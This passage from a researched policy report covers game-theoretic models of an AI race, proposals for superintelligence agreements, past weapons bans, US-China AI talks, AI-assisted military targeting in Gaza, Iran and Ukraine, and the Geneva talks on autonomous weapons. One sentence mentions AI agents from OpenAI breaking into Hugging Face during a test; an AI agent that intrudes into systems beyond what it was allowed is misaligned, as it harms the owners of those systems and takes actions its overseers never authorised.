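This is an assurance game. A still prefers to race if B races, but if B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, so neither country wants to be the first to break an agreement. With these numbers, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once the shared loss exceeds 2 points, the average gain from racing against a careful rival.

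Each side must still trust the other. With a loss of 4 points, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. With a loss of 20 points, 10% would be enough. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue on similar grounds that even far from perfect verification could support an agreement on superintelligence. They think the dangers of a race are extreme, partly because a country might start a war to stop a rival from gaining total military dominance.

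But both countries have to see the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries have the same beliefs about it. If the United States rated the danger at 4 points and China rated it at 1, China would race, and the United States would then race too.

Companies face similar choices, but a government can change their payoffs. In the first table, a guaranteed fine of 3 points for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. A domestic law could therefore hold American companies to a limit they would not keep voluntarily, as long as the government enforced it, but nobody can fine the United States or China.

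The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) illustrates why companies might need such a law. In each round, two unsafe players earn 2 points each and two safe players earn 1. Over the whole race, however, two safe players can expect 59 points each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both players do better if both are safe once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, but a company that thinks only about its next release would still choose the unsafe option.

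### How likely and how bad

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple test for whether a country should stop if its rival has stopped. If it continues, it either wins or loses control of what it builds. Stopping is better if

probability of losing control > W / (W + D)

where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad losing control would be. If the two are equally large, the probability has to exceed 50%. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10% is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough.

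The formula leaves out the harm from coming second because a rival that has really stopped cannot win, but that harm matters a great deal if the rival may be cheating. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build its own, so a government can race even when it takes extinction seriously.

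Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also calculate when a country should pause even though its rival is racing. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these thresholds for how bad losing control must be, as a multiple of how good winning would be:

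| Belief about whether anyone can build superintelligence | To keep a mutual pause | To pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly confident | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Less certain | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The country that is behind is harder to persuade. If the leader would win an equal race 80% of the time, it has almost no reason to break a mutual pause. Under the more confident assumption, the follower would keep the pause only if losing control were at least 3.1 times as bad as winning would be good. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, so China would currently be more tempted to break a pause.

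The model has an important weakness as an argument for a ban. In the model, a country that "pauses" can still win, but more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe. This is closer to Amodei's pacing than to a prohibition under which nobody wins.

Governments are also made up of people whose interests can differ from their country's. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party facing an election may prefer policies that harm the country later. A reader of the LessWrong post added that a leader might hope superintelligence would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Such a leader might accept a risk most citizens would reject.

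### How soon the others find out

Suppose two countries play the first table once a year for about ten years, and each will race permanently once it discovers that the other has cheated. A country that hides its cheating for one year gets 7 points that year and 5 in each of the next nine, for a total of 52. It would have got 60 by keeping the agreement, so it comes out ahead only if it hides the cheating for more than five years. Fast detection can therefore protect an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma, though Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment does not work if nobody notices the violation.

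A cheater might use superintelligence to gain a decisive lead before the others could punish it, so they would need to discover the cheating before then. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines monitoring devices built into AI chips, notes that with nearly immediate detection, a cheater might have only hours to gain that lead. Without such devices, the time available depends on the size of the violation. A small hidden cluster would take years to match today's largest training runs, but a government that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

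A country may also leave the agreement legally. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice, because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Scher and colleagues propose a year's notice, which would give the remaining members more time to respond, but a government that felt threatened might cheat instead of waiting.

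### Four kinds of weapons ban

Past bans allow a rough test of the theory.

| Ban | Who stayed out | How others check | How well it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently (1995) | North Korea and Iran, among others | No inspections | Apparently no use in war |
| Using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines (1997) | United States, Russia, China and India, among others | Members' annual reports, with fact-finding missions if needed | Members destroyed tens of millions of mines, but five European countries have left |
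| Developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons (1972) | Israel, while Egypt signed but never ratified | No inspections | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water (1963) | France and China | Satellites, air samples and other sensors | Members moved their tests underground |
| All nuclear test explosions (1996) | India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and the United States and China never ratified | A global sensor network | Not in force, but tests have been very rare since 1998 |

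Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding lasers. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising such a weapon and the US Army was developing another, yet both countries eventually joined. Soldiers could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs or dazzle people temporarily, and they had many other ways to disable an enemy. Breaking the ban would have brought condemnation for very little military gain.

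Mines were more useful, which made agreement harder. After talks within the CCW produced only tighter restrictions in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban elsewhere. They finished in little more than a year, without several of the largest military powers. The treaty held well among its members for over 25 years. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026) connects the recent European withdrawals to threats from Russia. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all border Russia, which never joined. A country at war can't leave the treaty until the war is over, so governments that feared an invasion had a reason to leave before one began.

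The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty, then used a civilian organisation as cover to expand a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

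Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the United States was also hiding a biological weapons programme, and an assurance game can fail through this kind of mistrust. Katzke and Futerman expect rational governments to need little enforcement once they understand the danger, but the Soviet government cheated even though it could see that germs might infect its own people.

Nuclear tests were easier to monitor than AI because other countries can detect traces of an above-ground explosion from far away. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the 1963 treaty still allowed those tests. The two countries and Britain had stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but in 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed with a large series of explosions.

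### What AI shares with those weapons

Bans lasted best when armies had little use for the weapon or when others could easily see a violation. Katzke and Futerman draw on research suggesting that technologies with both civilian and military uses are also easier to control when inspectors can tell the military version from the civilian one, and when the technology isn't spread throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors checking a widespread technology for violations may learn too many secrets.

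General-purpose AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could meet both, because training it would require enormous data centres and nobody yet depends on it. They accept that this would change if scattered or much smaller clusters were enough. For now, the largest training runs are hard to hide, as nuclear tests are. But a country gains little military advantage from a single illegal test, while one successful violation of a superintelligence ban might be decisive. Frontier AI also promises far more wealth and power than blinding lasers did.

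Autonomous weapons resemble mines in that they are cheap and useful, and some major powers would probably stay out of a ban. A treaty might still reduce production and make the weapons less acceptable, but members that felt threatened might leave. A ban limited to weapons that target people would be narrow, like the ban on blinding lasers, though a drone that hunts soldiers is much more useful than a laser that blinds them. Compliance would be hard to check, as it is with biological weapons, because a government could hide the forbidden function inside legal equipment.

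### What Trump and Xi agreed

An agreement on frontier AI would depend above all on the United States and China. Their presidents discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026, first in Washington and then in Shenzhen. Officials had already held a first AI dialogue as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

On 24 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The Chinese account put more weight on cooperation. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi told Trump their countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

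By the end of the visit, the United States and China had agreed to a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round due by November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Trump uses that term for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not specifically about systems that surpass humans. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

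If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the channel could help Washington explain that it had not ordered an attack. That would be valuable in a crisis, but neither the channel nor the dialogue limits what anyone may build.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much weaker, because it would allow a general to order an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

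China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention this agreement. It reports that Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the military agreement would work. Without an agreed text, neither could show that the other had broken the agreement. Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

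Competition continued around the talks. Three days beforehand, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

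### How far China's position goes

China supports international rules on AI more openly than the United States does. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September that the UN should have the central role and that China was ready to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump has rejected that role for the UN.

Xi has called for human control of AI, but not for anyone to stop developing more capable systems. A company could say it supports human control while training the largest model in the world. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. China's statements are therefore some evidence that its leaders worry about losing control of AI, but little evidence that they would accept a cap on training.

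In 2018, Chinese diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. A Chinese working paper for the 2022 Geneva talks divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It described an unacceptable weapon as one that kills, works without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once launched, strikes indiscriminately and can learn to behave in ways people did not expect.

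If a weapon is unacceptable only when it has all of these features, a ban would cover almost nothing. A drone that hunts people carrying rifles would be acceptable if an operator could call it off. China can therefore support a prohibition in principle without giving up most of the weapons that the ICRC wants to ban.

### Whether one country should stop first

The Sanders–Casar pause would begin in the United States without waiting for China. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as quoted by Roussel and colleagues.

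The size of that advantage depends on how long the pause lasts. If American companies stopped completely and China continued at its present speed, a seven-month lead would disappear in seven months. Amodei's 60-day wait would shorten the lead by much less, 55 days over four models in the earlier example, or about a quarter of it. A unilateral speed limit is therefore much easier to defend than a pause with no end date, unless the pause persuades China to join or export controls slow China down.

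Roussel and colleagues' calculations also support pausing together rather than alone. In their winner-takes-all example, a government that considers loss of control bad enough will keep to a mutual pause, but it would have to consider it more than five times as bad to stop alone. Someone as worried as Yudkowsky and Soares would easily pass the threshold for stopping alone, but few governments appear to be close to it.

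The history of unilateral restraint is mixed. President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty. His decision helped produce one, but the Soviet Union joined it and cheated. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and the two superpowers signed the partial test ban that August. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests in 1985, but the United States kept testing and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987.

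Kennedy's approach fits the assurance game best, because he offered restraint without promising to maintain it if others refused. Demis Hassabis and Amodei have made similar conditional offers on behalf of their companies. Such offers carry little risk if nobody expects a rival to accept, so they prove little until someone acts on them.

Scher and colleagues propose that governments work toward a full agreement in stages, starting with sharing information and building confidence, since the political will for it does not yet exist. Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than verification.

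Congress could combine these ideas by ordering a three-month pause on the largest training runs and extending it only if China accepted the same limit and allowed inspections. If China refused, the United States would lose at most three months of its seven-month lead, assuming Chinese companies did not speed up.

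## Whether human control survives AI-assisted targeting

The United States and China both say that people should stay involved in military decisions. Armies that use AI to choose targets can say they already meet this standard because a person approves the strikes. But approval protects civilians only if that person has good information and enough time to reject a bad target.

### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

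American forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. EGIC, a research centre, describes uses of AI in all six. A slightly different division makes it easier to see what a person can check.

| Step | What AI can do | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Pick out vehicles, buildings or people in drone and satellite images | Whether the object is really there |
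| Identify | Combine images, phone signals and records to judge whether it is military | Whether the evidence is recent and comes from separate sources |
| Assess | Estimate civilian harm, rank targets and suggest weapons | Who is nearby, and whether the estimate has missed anyone |
| Approve | Summarise the case for an attack | Whether the attack is lawful, given enough time and access to the evidence |
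| Strike | Steer the weapon to its target | Whether anything has changed, as long as someone can still call off the attack |
| Review | Compare images from before and after | Who died, and which step went wrong |

The US military's Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, covers most of this cycle in one program. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around a possible target in live video, and analysts confirm or correct the label. A user can then compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result. Language models answer analysts' questions and look for patterns in thousands of detections.

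A person can quickly confirm that targeting software has detected a truck, but finding out whose truck it is can take days. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was treating it as a threat.

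Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute warns that mistakes can build up because armies link several algorithms together, and each one passes its flaws to the next. If three programs in a row are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. An officer who sees only the final recommendation may be unable to tell where an error occurred.

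### Why a 90% accurate classifier can be mostly wrong

Suppose an army uses software to look for combatants, who make up 2% of the people in a city of 100,000. The software correctly classifies 90% of combatants and 90% of civilians.

| | Flagged as combatants | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 combatants | 1,800 | 200 |
| 98,000 civilians | 9,800 | 88,200 |

The share of flagged people who really are combatants is

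1,800 / (1,800 + 9,800) ≈ 16%

Of the people the software flags as combatants, 84% are civilians. It misidentifies only one civilian in ten, but there are 49 times as many civilians as combatants.

A careful human check would help a great deal. If officers judged each flagged person separately, with the same 90% accuracy, they would approve 1,620 combatants and 980 civilians, so 62% of approved targets would be combatants. This works only if the officers use evidence the software didn't use, because people who look at the same misleading phone records tend to repeat its mistakes.

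A superficial check helps much less. Suppose officers confirm only that each target is male. If all the combatants and half the flagged civilians are men, the officers approve 1,800 combatants and 4,900 civilians, so only 27% of the approved targets are combatants.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military, the IDF, has acknowledged using software to help it produce targets in Gaza. The two systems that have drawn the most attention are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites, and Lavender, which assesses people.

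Most of what outsiders know about how officers used Lavender comes from anonymous testimony. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the army treated the software's output "as if it were a human decision". According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, which it could not verify, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent only seconds on many of them, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was only 90% accurate. One officer put the usual check at about 20 seconds, according to an extract in Longreads (2024).

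The reports do not make clear what "90% accurate" meant. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, and the classifier in the example above would flag about 255,000 of them, nearly seven times the 37,000 reportedly on the list. The officers may have meant that nine out of ten people on the list were militants. About 3,700 people would then be on it by mistake, far fewer than in the example but still a large number if the only other check is the target's sex.

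The IDF disputes the officers' account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes a reply in which the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. According to The Conversation, the IDF also said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' testimony could be accurate even if this rule exists, since busy officers may not examine each target properly.

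Some outside researchers also think the reports of very short reviews were probably incorrect (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They cite later journalism, not their own investigation, and conclude that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike.

Reporters interviewed more than a dozen people for an article carried by the NZ Herald. People familiar with the IDF's practices said the military had greatly increased the number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike. Some argued that automation made this easier, because software could quickly generate large numbers of targets, including low-level militants. If they are right, a stricter limit on civilian deaths would have saved more lives than longer reviews, because an officer could correctly identify a militant and still approve an attack on a crowded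 home.

There is better evidence of a flaw in the software Israel used in its 2021 conflict in Gaza. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes a study of that conflict that found the army had kept data on confirmed targets but not on the possible targets its analysts had rejected. Engineers therefore had few examples of false alarms to train the software on. The army may have fixed this since. None of these accounts shows that a software error caused a particular civilian's death.

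### Maven in the Iran war

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. By 9 April the total was over 13,000, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decisions.

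The language model's role is less certain. Maven includes Anthropic's Claude, and The Decoder cites a Washington Post report that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

The number of strikes does not measure how carefully people checked the targets. Planners had probably prepared many of the first targets long before the war, and many people can review targets at once. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people used Maven to match the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people worked 12 hours each and did nothing but review 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. With 2,000 people, each target would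 get 24 hours. The larger staff spent much of its time collecting data, so the loss of careful thought may be much smaller than the difference between these figures. But with a smaller staff, fewer people could notice a mistake.

The worst known incident came on the first day, when missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). By September, the US military had not officially accepted responsibility, although American officials had told The New York Times that an investigation found the United States responsible (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

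The claim that AI contributed to the strike rests mainly on a Bloomberg investigation from September. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had all contributed. Erfan's headline goes further by blaming only AI, one of the four causes. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed and the military had not properly updated its records.

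David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He was probably right, but this is not very reassuring. If the person who approved the strike saw the same outdated record as the software, more time to study the record would not have revealed the school. People working without AI could have made the same mistake, so no one can judge how much difference Maven made unless the Pentagon publishes its review.

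Central Command has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could work if the checking software uses newer data than the software that proposes the targets, or data from different sources. If both rely on the same records, the checking software will probably confirm the other's mistakes.

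### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

The dispute over Gaza and Iran is mostly about software that recommends targets, but in Ukraine software increasingly also controls the last part of a drone's flight. The pilot of a small attack drone watches live video and steers by radio, but the signal often fails near the target because of jamming or because the drone drops behind a hill. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it.

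The person still identifies the target and approves the attack, but may lose the ability to stop it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. In that time, a civilian could reach the target vehicle or its crew could surrender. Homing missiles have the same limitation. Most treaty proposals would not count this kind of drone as an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target.

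Ukraine and Russia have both used terminal guidance, but it is harder to establish how often drones choose their own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine is Russia's enemy, though it said it had examined the drone's electronics. A drone that can choose targets may still mostly attack ones a pilot has marked, and outsiders can rarely tell from a video of the explosion who chose the target.

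In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer says the Minab strike exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

### How often people follow bad advice

Critics of human approval often cite automation bias (trusting a machine too readily), but researchers have rarely tested it on soldiers.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person judged whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each picture. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as well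 tested.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from an AI, the chance of changing an answer was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make people trust it more than they should. But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these figures measure the AI's influence, not the harm it did.

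Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

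Military training may explain the gap, but the study cannot prove it, because the cadets had also been much better at the task during practice and took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. The cadets did respond more sensibly than the public to information about the source's quality. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the source was well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

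Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than excessive trust. The 45% figure is probably too high, because the trials counted seem to include people who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues analysed 1,592 trials for the public, but 702 people with five easy rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce only about 1,560.

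Other research suggests that automation bias depends partly on whether people care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did the kind of task they did at work. Many of the studies that found a strong bias had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and these workers had little reason to be careful.

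The results are mildly encouraging for armies that train their officers well. But the cadets could compare an aircraft's wings with a guide, while an officer may be unable to verify that a man in a video belongs to an armed group. The cadets also didn't have to review hundreds of targets while exhausted and under attack. According to an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more of these mistakes when a system is almost always right. An officer who has seen 500 good recommendations may not look closely at the next one.

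Ignoring a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification and shot the plane down.

### Whether AI has made strikes more precise

"Precise" can mean that a weapon hits what someone aimed at or that the person aimed at the right thing. The evidence that AI improves precision is much stronger in the first sense. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs one or two drones to hit a target instead of five to ten, and fewer drones crash elsewhere.

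AI could plausibly also help armies avoid the wrong targets. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* uses an analysis of several thousand real incidents to identify how civilians come to harm and where AI might help. Armies keep lists of hospitals, schools and other places they must not attack, but these lists can go out of date. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* suggests supplementing them with phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers, which staff cannot sort through by hand in time. An AI search of such data might have found the school in Minab. So far, the evidence is mainly about what AI could do rather than lives it has saved.

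The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where American forces began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years on either side, using records from the monitoring group Airwars. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

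| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the earlier period had only about nine such strikes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia earlier in 2017. The figures therefore do not show that AI made strikes more dangerous, but they count against any claim that it brought a large and obvious improvement.

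### Records that could settle the dispute

Researchers cannot make a better comparison because the US military keeps secret which strikes used AI. Its own officials sometimes seem not to know, though a reliable log would tell them. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. Weeks later, a senior official boasted that AI had helped identify the targets in that series of strikes, but Central Command then said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). A spokesperson for the operation gave Airwars a third answer, that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point".

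For each suggested target, an army could record:

- what the software recommended, which version made the recommendation and how old its data were
- how long each reviewer spent and which evidence they opened
- whether the reviewer rejected the target, and why
- who died in the strike, including findings from investigators outside the unit that carried it out

The army would also have to test the software on people and places like those in the actual war and report its error rates for civilians and combatants separately. As the example of the city shows, overall accuracy can be high even when most of the people on the software's list are civilians.

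These records would be most useful together. Suppose tests show that 30 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, but officers reject only 2. At least 28 of the 98 targets they approve must be wrong, so the human check is nearly useless. If officers rejected 30 and later investigations confirmed most of their choices, the check would be working well. Review times alone are a poor guide. An officer may need only twenty seconds to approve an attack on a radar that analysts have watched for a week, but an hour of review may not catch a mistake if every document describes a building as it was ten years ago.

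Armies could also test their reviewers by slipping known false targets into training exercises, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. If officers caught 95 out of 100 at a normal pace but only 60 when the pace doubled, commanders would have good evidence for limiting the pace of reviews.

To find out whether AI reduces civilian harm, researchers would then compare strikes with and without it under the same rules, in similar places and against similar targets. An army could give the records to independent inspectors with security clearance, who would publish only the totals, so it would not have to publish the locations or methods.

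## Whether the Geneva talks can produce a treaty

No treaty requires armies to keep records like these. The CCW is the main place where governments might agree on any rules for autonomous weapons. In September 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a text setting out what such rules could contain. In November the CCW's members gave themselves until 2028 to write an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be binding.

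### Three years of drafting

The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the experts' 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. He described the process in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. In the second session of 2024, he offered a single draft that combined the delegations' proposals. It became known as the rolling text because he kept revising it, and it led the delegations to discuss specific wording instead of general positions.

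Support for turning the draft into law grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states called it a good enough basis for negotiations. By the end of the March 2026 session, the number had passed 70 after a group of African states joined, according to WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation. By September it was 76, and Human Rights Watch noted that 70 of them were parties to the CCW. Those 70 are 55% of the CCW's 128 parties, which would be enough to win a vote, but the CCW does not make decisions by voting.

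The last session had to finish on Friday 4 September, so In den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past midnight without changing its official date. The experts adopted their report by consensus early on Saturday.

### What the experts agreed

The agreed elements cover:

- a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons
- the law of armed conflict, with restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with it
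- human judgement and control, and how people should exercise them
- measures to reduce risks during a weapon's life, including a requirement that people can understand its likely effects
- responsibility and accountability

The definition of lethal autonomous weapons was among the hardest points to negotiate. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers disliked the word "identify". A weapon that selected and attacked its own targets might fall outside the definition if a person had identified them.

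Before the adoption, In den Bosch explained how to read the definition, according to a United Nations transcript. He said a system should be judged by what it can do, not what its designers meant it for. A drone that waits for an operator's approval would count as autonomous if the army could switch this setting off and let it find and attack targets on its own, even if the manufacturer sold it as a piloted drone. This closes an obvious loophole, but drones that always need approval would still fall outside the definition.

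In den Bosch also distinguished between a group of targets that people have chosen and a category of targets that the weapon searches for. A missile does not count as autonomous if an officer picks out a column of six tanks and the missile chooses among them, but it does if the officer sends it to find any tank in the valley.

### What the experts left out

The text lost several of its strictest provisions during drafting. Earlier drafts would have limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The July 2026 draft had neither that limit nor a ban on weapons that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the experts to add both, so that the text would do more than restate existing law. The ICRC still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations.

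On 3 September, the day before the deadline, In den Bosch removed another paragraph. Austria regretted the loss because the paragraph dealt with manufacturing, among other things. In den Bosch's explanation, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows how seeking consensus gradually weakens a text. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" could have made existing duties look optional, so he deleted the paragraph and left the subject to future negotiations.

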